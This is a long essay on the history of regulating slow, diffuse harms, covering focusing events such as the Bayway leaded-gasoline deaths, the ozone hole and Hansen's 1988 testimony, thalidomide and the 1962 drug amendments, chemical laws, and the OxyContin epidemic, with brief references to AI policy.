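An expert body that must agree on every statement may settle for the mildest version. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The figures left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because scientists could not yet model it with confidence. The summary mentioned this, but a reader who looked only at the numbers would have missed it. In 2012 Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found that the sea had been rising about 60% faster than the panel's earlier central projections, although its temperature projections had been accurate. In 2021 the panel's likely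 range for 2100 was 28 centimetres to about 1 metre.

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) described this pattern as "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and fear being embarrassed by a false alarm more than by an underestimate. The IPCC has also overstated a danger. Its 2007 report said, without a sound basis, that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and the panel withdrew the claim in 2010. Critics used the mistake to attack the whole organization, and such attacks give authors another reason to be cautious.

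Exposure limits for toxic substances show a similar tendency over a longer period. Grandjean reports in *Science for precautionary decision‑making* that regulators have lowered nearly all of them as studies found harm at levels that experts had thought safe. He attributes part of the problem to scientists calling a study "negative" when it was too small to detect an effect, which officials may take as evidence of safety.

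An assessment can also review only the research that exists. Grandjean and his colleagues counted references to chemicals in 78 environmental and toxicology journals from 2000 to 2009. They found 8,926 for lead and a total of 352 for thirteen widely produced chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency had listed as urgently needing study. Five of the thirteen had none.

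## When a sudden event led to action

Even when an assessment is clear, officials have other demands on their attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. These moments, which he called policy windows, are brief and seldom result from statistics. Kingdon thought most problems needed a push from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience.

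Crises that do this are called focusing events. Thomas Birkland studied four kinds in *After Disaster*: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In a later paper, Birkland argued that Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was too broad. Under Birkland's narrower definition, a focusing event is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Writers on AI safety use "warning shot" for something similar.

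Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) described how public attention to a problem rises and falls. At first only experts worry about it. Then the public discovers it, becomes alarmed, and expects a quick solution. People lose interest after they learn what the solution would cost. Downs thought this cycle was most likely when a minority suffers from an arrangement that benefits the majority. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea and found that government agencies were busiest at or just after the peak of public concern.

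A slow, diffuse harm meets almost none of Birkland's conditions. If the theory is right, such a harm will get attention mainly when an event such as a factory accident or a heat wave makes it visible, and officials will tend to respond to what they have just seen.

### Bayway and the return of leaded gasoline

Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. By the autumn of 1924 the additive had killed six or seven of the workers who made it, at a General Motors plant in Dayton, Ohio, and a DuPont plant at Deepwater, New Jersey. Few outsiders noticed. Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?* that a local editor later told the New York Times he had printed nothing about one death because DuPont would "suppress things about the lead plant".

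Standard Oil opened a third plant that September at its Bayway refinery, across the harbour from New York City. Workers used pikes, boots and their hands to push lead residue through a grid in the floor. On 23 October one of them, Ernest Oelgert, ran across the factory floor shouting that hooded figures were after him. He died in hospital two days later. By the end of the month five of the 49 workers were dead and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms.

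New York had the most competitive newspapers in the world, and the story was soon on front pages across the country. The refinery's chief chemist told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Kovarik (1993) suspects in *The Ethyl Controversy* that the chemist had lead poisoning himself at the time. An invisible poison that drove men mad was especially frightening because people remembered the First World War, in which gas had injured about 70,000 American soldiers.

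The accident also influenced what experts warned about. Yandell Henderson, who had studied gas warfare, first told the newspapers that a car in trouble on Fifth Avenue could release enough gas to cause mania in passers-by. He was thinking of an earlier plan to give each car a separate tank of the pure additive. Two days later he warned about lead dust from exhaust instead.

Standard Oil replied that gasoline contained only about one part of the additive in a thousand, so motorists could not suffer as the workers had. This was correct, but the company had not answered the question about dust. New Jersey, New York City and Philadelphia stopped sales anyway, and New York's ban lasted more than three years. Filling stations in the Midwest kept selling the fuel. On 31 October the US Bureau of Mines reported that its animal tests indicated little danger to the public. Two Harvard scientists objected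 that the Bureau had constantly ventilated the animals' chambers, which kept the lead dust from settling as it would in a street or garage.

By late November the New York Times had published an editorial saying there was no reason to abandon leaded gasoline. Henderson revived the dispute in April 1925 with the speech in which he made his forecast. He said Congress might pass a law on harmful substances if the fuel "kills enough people soon enough to impress the public", but he thought it more likely that conditions would worsen too gradually for people to notice. His reasoning explains why a slow poison might never open what Kingdon, nearly sixty years later, called a policy window.

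Kovarik writes that the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales in early May, but Rosner and Markowitz place the decision at the end of the Surgeon General's conference on 20 May. The Public Health Service had no legal power to ban the fuel, so the conference could only inform and persuade. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, answered that it had been no gift to the workers it killed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading specialist in industrial poisons, said that a company could control conditions inside a factory but nobody could control them across a whole country.

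Participants had expected several days of discussion, including a session on safer additives. The organizers decided at the last minute that substitutes were outside the scope of the conference, and the conference ended after one day. The Public Health Service was part of the Treasury, headed by Andrew Mellon, whose family had an oil company that distributed the fuel. Kovarik suspects pressure from above but found no document that proves it.

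The Surgeon General then appointed the committee that reported in January 1926. Its staff examined five groups of men for stippling, a speckling of the red blood cells that lead can cause. A draft from December 1925 gives these results:

| Group | Men examined | Share with definite stippling |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 | 12% |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 | 12% |
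| Garage workers handling unleaded gasoline | 21 | 24% |
| Garage workers handling leaded gasoline | 57 | 46% |
| Workers in dusty lead industries | 61 | 93% |

Stippling was almost twice as common in garages that handled leaded gasoline, but the comparison group had only 21 men, so the difference could have been due to chance. The committee gave more weight to the absence of outright lead poisoning among the drivers and garage workers. That was a sensible test of whether leaded gasoline poisoned its users as the pure additive had poisoned workers at Bayway. But it could not detect a small loss of intelligence in children, because the staff examined only working men, after about two years of exposure. One member, David Edsall of Harvard, warned that the committee would be presenting a "half-baked report" if it did not study the effects on other people.

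The measures that followed dealt mainly with acute poisoning. Filling stations put up labels telling customers not to use the fuel for cleaning. Ethyl accepted a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of additive per gallon. DuPont's engineers got Ethyl to cancel a contract with a Denver manufacturer that took no safety precautions. Sales resumed in the spring of 1926.

The inquiry would probably not have happened without Bayway, but its verdict then became useful to the seller, Ethyl. In 1928 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, cited the verdict to New York City's health advisers, and in 1934 he gave Ethyl's president letters of introduction to health officials across Latin America. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop calling leaded gasoline dangerous, as Needleman and Gee recount. The first American limit on lead in gasoline to protect the general public's health came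 in December 1973, 49 years after Bayway, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009).

### Did the ozone hole produce the Montreal Protocol?

Governments were already negotiating over CFCs when the British paper on the ozone hole appeared in May 1985. In March they had signed the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs, and had asked for a further agreement on limits by 1987 if possible. They signed that agreement, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987. Because the timetable predated the paper, the order of events does not show that the discovery of the hole caused the treaty.

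Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators did not discuss the Antarctic ozone hole and worked from computer models of the global ozone layer. This was sensible, because a treaty based on the hole would have been hard to defend if CFCs had turned out not to be the cause.

The political scientist Karen Litfin also interviewed participants, and disagreed about what the silence meant. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994) she argued that the hole created a sense of crisis in which precaution seemed reasonable, even though delegates kept the hole off the agenda. The change in governments' positions gives her some support. In early 1985 the main dispute was between a ban on spray cans and a cap on production capacity. Two and a half years later the same governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs. But the effect of the hole can't be separated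 from the effects of other changes over the same period. Scientists had completed a joint assessment, DuPont had come out in favour of international limits, and a lawsuit by an environmental group had given the US government a deadline for deciding on further domestic rules.

The ozone hole probably helped the 1987 treaty somewhat, but it did more to tighten the treaty later, once scientists could explain the hole. The evidence for this later effect is also stronger. Two weeks after the signing, scientists announced the first results of the Antarctic flights, which pointed to chlorine as the cause. In March 1988, scientists reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont decided to stop making CFCs. In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries forward to 1996.

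It was also an unusual focusing event. The loss had been growing since the 1970s, but no one could see it and no one had fallen ill from it. The sudden event was the publication of the measurement, followed by satellite images that newspapers could print.

### The summer of 1988

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a US Senate committee in November 1987 that the greenhouse effect was warming the planet, but the press hardly noticed. He testified to the same committee again on 23 June 1988, during a severe drought and on a day when Washington reached about 98°F (37°C). He said he was 99% confident that the warming was a real trend and not a natural fluctuation. The New York Times put the story on its front page.

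The two hearings come close to a natural experiment, since the witness, the committee and most of the message were the same. Hansen had newer temperature data in June and spoke more bluntly, but the weather was the largest difference. Timothy Wirth, the senator who arranged the June hearing, had wanted a hot day. He later said his staff had opened the windows overnight so that the air conditioning wouldn't cool the room. He has since said he learned this was untrue.

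The share of Americans who said they knew of the greenhouse effect rose from 38% in a 1981 poll to 58% in September 1988. The testimony's effect on policy is harder to find. A few days afterward, a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions, but its organizers had planned it well beforehand. The UN's climate panel first met that November, but the two agencies behind it had begun preparing for it in 1987. Senators introduced bills to cut emissions, but none passed. Congress passed a law in 1990 to coordinate climate research. The climate treaty of 1992 set no binding limits.

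Hansen himself told the senators that no one could blame a particular drought on greenhouse gases. Other scientists soon traced much of that year's drought to unusual temperatures in the Pacific Ocean. The heat had made a long-term trend easy to imagine, but people lost that reminder when the weather changed.

### Tobacco and asbestos

No comparable event explains the decline of smoking. The obvious candidate, the Surgeon General's report of January 1964, came out on a date officials chose and described deaths that had been accumulating for decades. Most of the fall in smoking came later and was gradual. The political scientists Rogan Kersh and James Morone describe how pressure for such a change can build step by step. In their account, which *a linear approach to issue attention* (2013) summarizes, research, self-help movements, hostility towards the industry and organized campaigns add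 to one another, and attention need not fade as it does in Downs's cycle.

With asbestos, even a well-documented death drew little public notice. Nellie Kershaw, a 33-year-old textile worker in Rochdale, in northern England, died of asbestosis in March 1924, seven months before Bayway. She had been ill for years, and no one else in the town collapsed the same week. A pathologist described her lungs in a medical journal, and her case contributed to the official survey of asbestos workers, which did not begin until 1928.

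In July 1982 British television broadcast *Alice: A Fight for Life*, a documentary that came closer to being a focusing event. It was about Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma after working for a few months at an asbestos factory as a teenager. The government soon announced stricter dust limits and began licensing contractors who removed asbestos. Exposure in Britain had already fallen a long way by then, so the film hastened the last stages of the correction.

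### When events help

Events seem to help most when a remedy is ready. Suppose suitable events arrive at random, once every ten years on average, and each holds attention for a year. Campaigners with a finished proposal will wait ten years on average. Campaigners who start writing at the first event and take two years to finish will miss it and have to wait for another, which brings their average wait to about 22 years. In 1988 the chemical industry was developing replacements for CFCs, but nobody had a cheap replacement for most uses of coal and oil. When the thalidomide disaster became news in the United States in 1962, a drug safety bill was already before Congress.

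The event also has to draw attention to the real cause. The Bayway accident drew attention to the concentrated additive, and officials dealt with that. A remedy for exhaust was arguably available too, since there were other ways to prevent engine knock, but the accident gave no one a reason to insist on it.

Finally, researchers need to have gathered evidence before the event, so that experts can explain what it means while people are still paying attention. Scientists had been researching CFCs for eleven years when the ozone hole was discovered, and they needed a little over two more years to test its cause decisively. In 1925, by contrast, there was almost no independent research on low doses of lead, and the committee had seven months to investigate.

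Three events are too few to establish these conditions, and hindsight makes the events look neater than they were. For example, a remedy can seem to have been ready only because a government later adopted it. A sudden event is also not always necessary, since the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 without one. The ozone hole suggests that people who measure a slow harm need not wait for an accident, because publishing a long record can turn a gradual change into sudden news.

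## Thalidomide and the review of drugs before sale

Doctors could recognize thalidomide's injuries without a long record of measurements. The disaster led Congress to strengthen ex ante review, which requires companies to show a regulator that a product is safe, effective or both before they sell it. Some people now propose the same approach for AI models.

### From harmless sedative to withdrawal

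Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, launched thalidomide as the sedative Contergan in late 1957 and marketed it mainly on its safety. An overdose of most sleeping pills could kill, but the company's scientists reported that mice survived more than 5,000 milligrams of thalidomide per kilogram of body weight, while 300 milligrams of phenobarbitone, an older sedative, killed half the mice given it. *The History of Thalidomide* explains that the scientists never measured how much of the drug reached the animals' blood. Thalidomide dissolves poorly, so the mice had absorbed very little. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the Distillers Company, which sold the drug in Britain, later found that a finely ground form in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice. Grünenthal had just started selling such a mixture for children.

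By 1960 West Germans were taking a million doses of thalidomide a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The drug also relieved nausea, so many pregnant women took it. Nobody had tested it on pregnant animals.

The first signs of harm were in adults. In October 1959 a neurologist named Voss told Grünenthal about three patients who had nerve damage after taking the drug for a year. The company replied that it knew of no such side effects, although doctors and pharmacists had been reporting cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April. Its representatives later tried to persuade another neurologist to withdraw or delay a paper on 20 patients. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage, and Grünenthal had to make the drug prescription-only.

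Meanwhile, doctors were seeing babies with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. On 4 May 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered his first such baby at a hospital with 4,000 births a year. By 8 June there had been two more. Thalidomide was the only drug that appeared in all three mothers' notes, and on 13 June McBride persuaded the hospital to stop using it. He also told Distillers' Australian staff, but head office did not receive their report until 21 November.

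In West Germany the paediatrician Widukind Lenz was sure that the cases had a single cause, but the first family he asked about new drugs gave him a list of ten that did not include Contergan, a brand of thalidomide. In August 1961 a colleague, H. Weicker, found the drug in 5 of 20 case histories. He dismissed it as the cause because he had heard, wrongly, that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such births. In November Lenz visited two more families and learned that both mothers had taken it. Weicker then rechecked his files and found 34 cases. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal, and on 16 November he sent the letter that led to the withdrawal.

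Companies sold thalidomide in 46 countries, and it injured more than 10,000 children (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). About 5,000 of them were West German. Up to 40% of severely affected babies died in infancy, and nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage.

### Why doctors found the cause quickly

If phocomelia normally occurs once in 50,000 births, McBride's hospital would see a case about every twelve years, and the chance of three in five weeks would be less than one in ten million. If thalidomide had instead caused three extra cases of more common birth defects, which together affect about 1.5% of babies, the hospital would have seen nine cases in those five weeks when it expected about six. A total that high occurs by chance about one time in eight, so McBride would have had no reason to check the notes.

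The injuries would have been hard to notice in national statistics too. Lenz and Knapp's *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (1962) reported that the new type of malformation affected 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg and that other types had not increased. If the same number of injuries had been spread over all the usual types, the total malformation rate would have risen only from about 1.5% to 1.7%.

Thalidomide harms an embryo only between about 20 and 36 days after fertilization, so doctors could limit their questions to a few weeks of the previous year. The harm also showed soon after exposure, so few cases were still to come when sales stopped. New cases almost disappeared within about nine months, which convinced the remaining doubters. One of them, the birth defects specialist Josef Warkany, had pointed out in April 1962 that some women who took the drug had healthy babies. Many of those women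 had taken it after the dangerous weeks.

The lag was under two weeks if Lenz's letter counts as the early warning, but about five months if the warning was the Sydney hospital's decision in June.

### How the United States largely escaped

In September 1960 the Richardson-Merrell company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide. Under a 1938 law, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, approval was automatic. To prevent this, a reviewer had to tell the company what was missing, and a new 60-day period began when the company resubmitted.

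The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. In an oral history published by the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors had expected a sleeping pill to be an easy start. But the chemist on the review found problems in the chemistry section, and the pharmacologist questioned how well people would absorb the drug. Kelsey thought most of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were testimonials rather than scientific studies, and she asked for better evidence.

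Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients with nerve damage. She asked Merrell for proof of safety and told it to ask its investigators about similar cases. In May she wrote that the company had apparently known about the damage and had not been forthright about it. She also asked about pregnancy, because several other drugs had recently harmed fetuses or newborns, and a drug that injured adults within months might injure a fetus too. The only pregnant women Merrell had studied were in late pregnancy. It offered a warning on the label but would not do a new study. Its representative, Joseph Murray, argued that any problem would already have appeared in Europe, and complained that the company was about to miss a second Christmas, the best season for selling sedatives.

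On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA about the German withdrawal. Kelsey was "very surprised". She had objected only because nobody had shown that the drug was safe, and she had not predicted deformed limbs.

The review therefore prevented a disaster by delaying the drug until births in other countries revealed the danger. If every country had waited, nobody would have learned of the danger until one of them approved the drug, unless a company had tested it on pregnant animals. Somers began such tests after the withdrawal, and by April 1962 he had reported deformed rabbits. Tests on mice alone might have missed the problem, because mice are less sensitive to thalidomide.

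Merrell gave the drug away despite Kelsey's refusals, since the law put few limits on supplying unapproved drugs to doctors for research. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. The company told many of these doctors that approval was near and that they need not bother much with records. It sent its first warning letters in December 1961, to only some of the doctors, and the FDA did not get the full list of doctors until April 1962.

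Kelsey recalled 17 affected American children, about ten from Merrell's samples and the rest from tablets obtained abroad. She thought the count was probably incomplete, since a doctor might give a patient samples and never see her again. *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits* (Weingartner, 2026) reports that survivors still dispute the official number.

### The 1962 amendments

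The law that followed had begun as an attempt to lower drug prices. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on companies that sold minor variants of old drugs at high prices, with exaggerated claims about what they could do. By the summer of 1962 his bill was losing momentum. In July he alerted the press to the thalidomide story, and the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's part in it. Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments unanimously, and President Kennedy signed them on 10 October. They made four main changes:

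- Companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using adequate and well-controlled studies.
- The FDA had 180 days to review an application, and a company could not sell a drug until the agency had approved it.
- Doctors who tested an unapproved drug had to obtain the patient's consent, unless they judged this infeasible or against the patient's interests.
- Companies had to report serious side effects after a drug went on sale.

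Regulations that took effect in 1963 also required companies to send the FDA their results from animal tests and their trial plans before giving a new drug to people.

The consent rule, the control of trials and the end of automatic approval all addressed weaknesses that thalidomide had exposed. Congress also passed the effectiveness rule, which had little to do with the disaster because thalidomide worked well as a sedative. That rule came from Kefauver's older complaint about worthless drugs. His proposals to weaken drug patents did not become law.

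### Did the law keep out good drugs?

The effectiveness rule also attracted the most criticism. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that it cost patients far more than it saved them. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as medicines from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

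n = a + bX + cP − kN,

where n is the number of new drugs in a year, X and P reflect prescription sales and spending on doctors about two years earlier, and N is the number of drugs already introduced. A growing market leads companies to develop more drugs, and a large existing stock leaves less room for new ones. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law.

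Losing those drugs would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman concluded that few of the drugs introduced in 1960–62 had been useless. He reasoned that doctors would gradually abandon a useless drug, so its sales would fall, but these drugs held on average 8.3% of their markets one year after launch and the same share after four years.

He then estimated the consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for new drugs and what they did pay. For each year's new drugs, this fell from $51.9 million to $9.9 million a year. Because a drug stays useful for many years, he treated the $42 million difference as a permanent annual loss and converted it to a single sum at an interest rate of 10%:

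$42 million / 0.10 = $420 million.

After adjustments, he put the loss at $300–400 million for each year the law was in force. He estimated that the law's overall effect, including savings on useless drugs and slightly higher prices, amounted to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

Peltzman supported his equation with figures from William Wardell, who had compared the United States with Britain. American companies introduced 13% more new drugs than British ones in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. Critics called this the "drug lag". If Britain shows what would have happened without the law, the law cut the number of new drugs by about 54%, compared with about 66% from Peltzman's equation for the same years. He thought the British comparison understated the effect because British companies also developed drugs to sell in the United States.

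The decline began before the law, which weakens this argument. The number of new drugs fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's equation accounts for that fall, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data. Thalidomide may also have made companies and doctors more cautious, whatever the law required.

His test for useless drugs is harder to accept. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a worthless drug for years and believe that it works. When the FDA reviewed older drugs under the new standard, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of these were combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman left out of most of his estimates. His own data also suggest that the law helped. Based on American Medical Association reviews, he classified 16 of 80 drugs (20%) from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative,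 compared with 9 of 94 (10%) from 1964–70. He discounted this because a difference that large had about a 7% probability of arising by chance.

Individual drugs can be evidence for or against strict review before sale. The FDA did not approve propranolol for high blood pressure until 1976, years after British doctors had begun to use it. But British patients also took practolol, a related heart drug that the FDA never approved. It damaged some users' eyes and abdominal linings before its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s.

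People harmed by a drug's delay are as hard to identify as those harmed by the delay of food irradiation, but newspapers printed photographs of the children thalidomide had injured. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency was to make faster decisions. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the agency's first review of a new drug took a median of 303 days in 2001–2010, compared with 366 at its European counterpart. Of the drugs that both approved, 64% reached the American market first. The FDA still required proof of effectiveness, so that requirement does not by itself make American approvals later than Europe's. But the comparison does not count the years companies spend on trials, or any drugs they never develop because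 trials cost too much.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. That year Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. Together these studies suggest that hiring more reviewers was worthwhile, but rushing them to meet a deadline may not be.

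### What review before sale can miss

Review before sale is best at catching injuries that appear during a trial. The hormone DES caused a cancer that appeared years later, in the daughters of women who had taken it. American doctors prescribed DES from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues described eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer. Seven of the eight mothers had taken DES while pregnant, but none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. Later that year the FDA warned doctors not to give it to pregnant women.

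About one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed the cancer, usually in her teens or twenties. If a trial had followed 3,000 daughters, the chance of seeing no cases at all would have been

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A company would therefore have needed to follow about 3,000 daughters for more than twenty years to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case. No practical system of review could require this for every drug.

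A test of effectiveness could still have prevented most of the harm. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues reported a trial of about 1,600 pregnant women in which DES prevented no more miscarriages than a placebo. Even a small chance of serious harm is enough reason to stop selling a drug that has no benefit, and regulators do not need to know what the harm will be. The 1962 law also applied to older drugs, but the FDA was slow to review them, and doctors kept prescribing DES to pregnant women until 1971.

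Approval also cannot ensure that people will use a drug as the reviewers expected, as the FDA learned after it approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1995. The same has happened with thalidomide, which doctors now prescribe for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and for complications of leprosy. In Brazil, some leprosy patients have shared their tablets with people who did not know the danger, and Vargesson reports that more children have been born with the same injuries.

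### Who must prove what about chemicals

Lawmakers have asked less of companies that make industrial chemicals than of drug companies. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without review. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new one, but did not have to test it first. In 2005 Congress's auditors reported that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. The EPA could order tests, but it first had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that exposure was substantial, which was difficult without test results.

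The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires companies to supply safety data on both old and new chemicals, under the slogan "no data, no market". The larger the quantity a company makes or imports, the more data it must provide. In 2016 Congress strengthened the American law, so that the EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before production begins. The laws also differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing:

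| Law | What the company must provide | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938–62 | Evidence of safety | Sales can begin after 60 days |
| US drugs, since 1962 | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | No sales |
| New US chemicals, 1976–2016 | A notice with any data it already has | Production can begin after 90 days |
| New US chemicals, since 2016 | A notice, plus any tests the EPA orders | No production |
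| EU chemicals, since 2007 | Safety data, for 1 tonne a year or more | Sales can begin about three weeks after registration |

REACH makes companies pay for the data, but registering a chemical does not establish that it is safe. To restrict most chemicals, European authorities must still show an unacceptable risk. Companies bear more of the burden for chemicals on a special list of the most hazardous. After a set date, a company needs permission to use one of these, and must show either that it can control the risk or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable substitute exists. Someone also has to check the data. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that many registrations for the highest-volume chemicals lacked legally required information, yet companies could keep selling those chemicals.

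## The opioid epidemic: how drug regulation failed

In 1995, the FDA approved Purdue Pharma's painkiller OxyContin under the review process that Congress had strengthened after thalidomide. Purdue launched the drug the next year. The tablets release oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, over twelve hours. Oxycodone was already in Schedule II, the strictest legal category for drugs with an accepted medical use. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) therefore limited how much companies could make, and patients needed a new prescription for every supply. State medical boards could also discipline doctors who prescribed it carelessly.

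### The label

OxyContin's original label included a statement that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". FDA officials had reasoned that people who abuse drugs want a sudden rush, which a slow-release tablet would not give them. According to GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors, the officials did not recognize that someone could dissolve the tablet and inject it, and they did not expect crushing to become widespread.

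Their reasoning held only for people who swallowed the tablet whole. According to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, it was already known in 1996 that crushing a tablet could extract 68% of the drug. Because each tablet held a twelve-hour dose, a crushed one had a far stronger effect than an ordinary pill. The label told patients not to crush the tablets, and GAO suspects that this warning showed some people how to misuse them.

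### A five-sentence letter

In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about the records of 39,946 hospital patients. Of these, 11,882 had received at least one opioid, and Porter and Jick found only four well-documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. The patients had taken their doses under supervision during short stays, so the letter gave no information about people taking opioids at home for months or years.

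In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues counted how often other authors had cited the letter; Becker's *BMJ* editorial gives the total as 608. Inverse reports that 439 of these (72%) used the letter as evidence that opioids were safe, and that citations increased after OxyContin's launch. Most citations did not mention that the patients were in hospital, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*. The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter* (2017) quotes a 1998 article that described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

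Purdue used the letter in its marketing. It also sent doctors 15,000 copies of a video in which a physician said that opioids cause addiction in fewer than 1% of patients. A 2015 review by Kevin Vowles and colleagues estimated the rate at 8–12% among people who take opioids for chronic pain. The citation count doesn't measure how many prescriptions the letter influenced, but it does mean that doctors could find the same claim in hundreds of articles that all relied on one weak source.

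### Sales bonuses and pain scores

Purdue increased its sales force from 318 in 1996 to 671 in 2000, and another company, Abbott, supplied at least 300 more representatives. GAO reports that bonuses tied to OxyContin rose from about $1 million in 1996 to $40 million in 2001. That year the average representative earned a salary of $55,000 and a bonus of $71,500. Representatives concentrated on doctors who already prescribed many opioids, and on family doctors who might start. Yearly OxyContin prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002.

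The FDA had 39 people to oversee the promotion of every prescription drug, and in 2001 companies sent it about 34,000 pieces of promotional material. Purdue never submitted the first version of its promotional video, although the rules required it to. It submitted a second version in February 2001, but the FDA did not review it until October 2002, after GAO had asked about it.

Many patients needed better pain treatment, as the World Health Organization had said since 1986. In 1995 the American Pain Society recommended that doctors treat pain as a "fifth vital sign" and ask about it routinely. The commission that accredits American hospitals introduced pain standards in 2001. Purdue was one of two drug companies that paid for the commission's courses on pain, and the only one allowed to distribute certain of its educational materials.

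A pain score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of what they care about, which here is the patient's health. An opioid can improve the score within hours, but the score does not measure a growing addiction.

### Quotas, suspicious orders and medical boards

The DEA based its national production quotas for oxycodone partly on past sales, and it told GAO that it had no direct measure of legitimate medical need. If marketing increased sales, the higher sales then supported a larger quota. The agency later gave Purdue less oxycodone than the company requested, but the national quota still rose from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, according to Southeast Texas Record's *Inspector general examines DEA's role in opioid epidemic*.

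The DEA also collected drug companies' reports of suspicious orders, such as a large order from a small-town pharmacy, which could show that pills were reaching illegal buyers. But the agency's database had entries from "very few registrants", as Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019) notes. Companies facing lawsuits later argued that they had stayed within the DEA's production limits, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019).

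State medical boards mostly waited for complaints. Boards in four of the affected states told GAO they had investigated doctors but could not say how many cases involved OxyContin. Many states had also passed laws that removed penalties for prescribing high doses over long periods, as *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* explains. Fifteen states ran prescription monitoring programmes, but few of them searched the data for unusual prescribing. Purdue used detailed data on individual doctors to plan sales visits, but did not begin checking those data for signs of abuse until October 2002.

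### Who saw it early

Some treatment centres were admitting people addicted to OxyContin in 1999. In 2000 a federal prosecutor warned doctors in Maine about the drug, and as many as half of the roughly 300 patients at one West Virginia clinic were being treated for OxyContin addiction. By 2003, 67% of state and local police agencies said people in their areas commonly diverted and abused the drug, according to the National Drug Intelligence Center's *OxyContin Diversion, Availability, and Abuse*.

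National data missed much of this. The main federal warning system collected reports from emergency departments in 21 metropolitan areas and medical examiners in 42. It could not produce estimates for the rural areas where the trouble began, rarely identified brands, and ran about a year late. By February 2002 the DEA had verified 146 deaths nationwide involving OxyContin in 2000 and 2001. A newspaper searched Florida autopsy reports and found more than 200 such deaths since 2000. The two counts cover different periods, and many of the dead had also taken other drugs, but the DEA had probably missed many deaths. In 2007 the DEA stopped using a database of medical examiners' reports.

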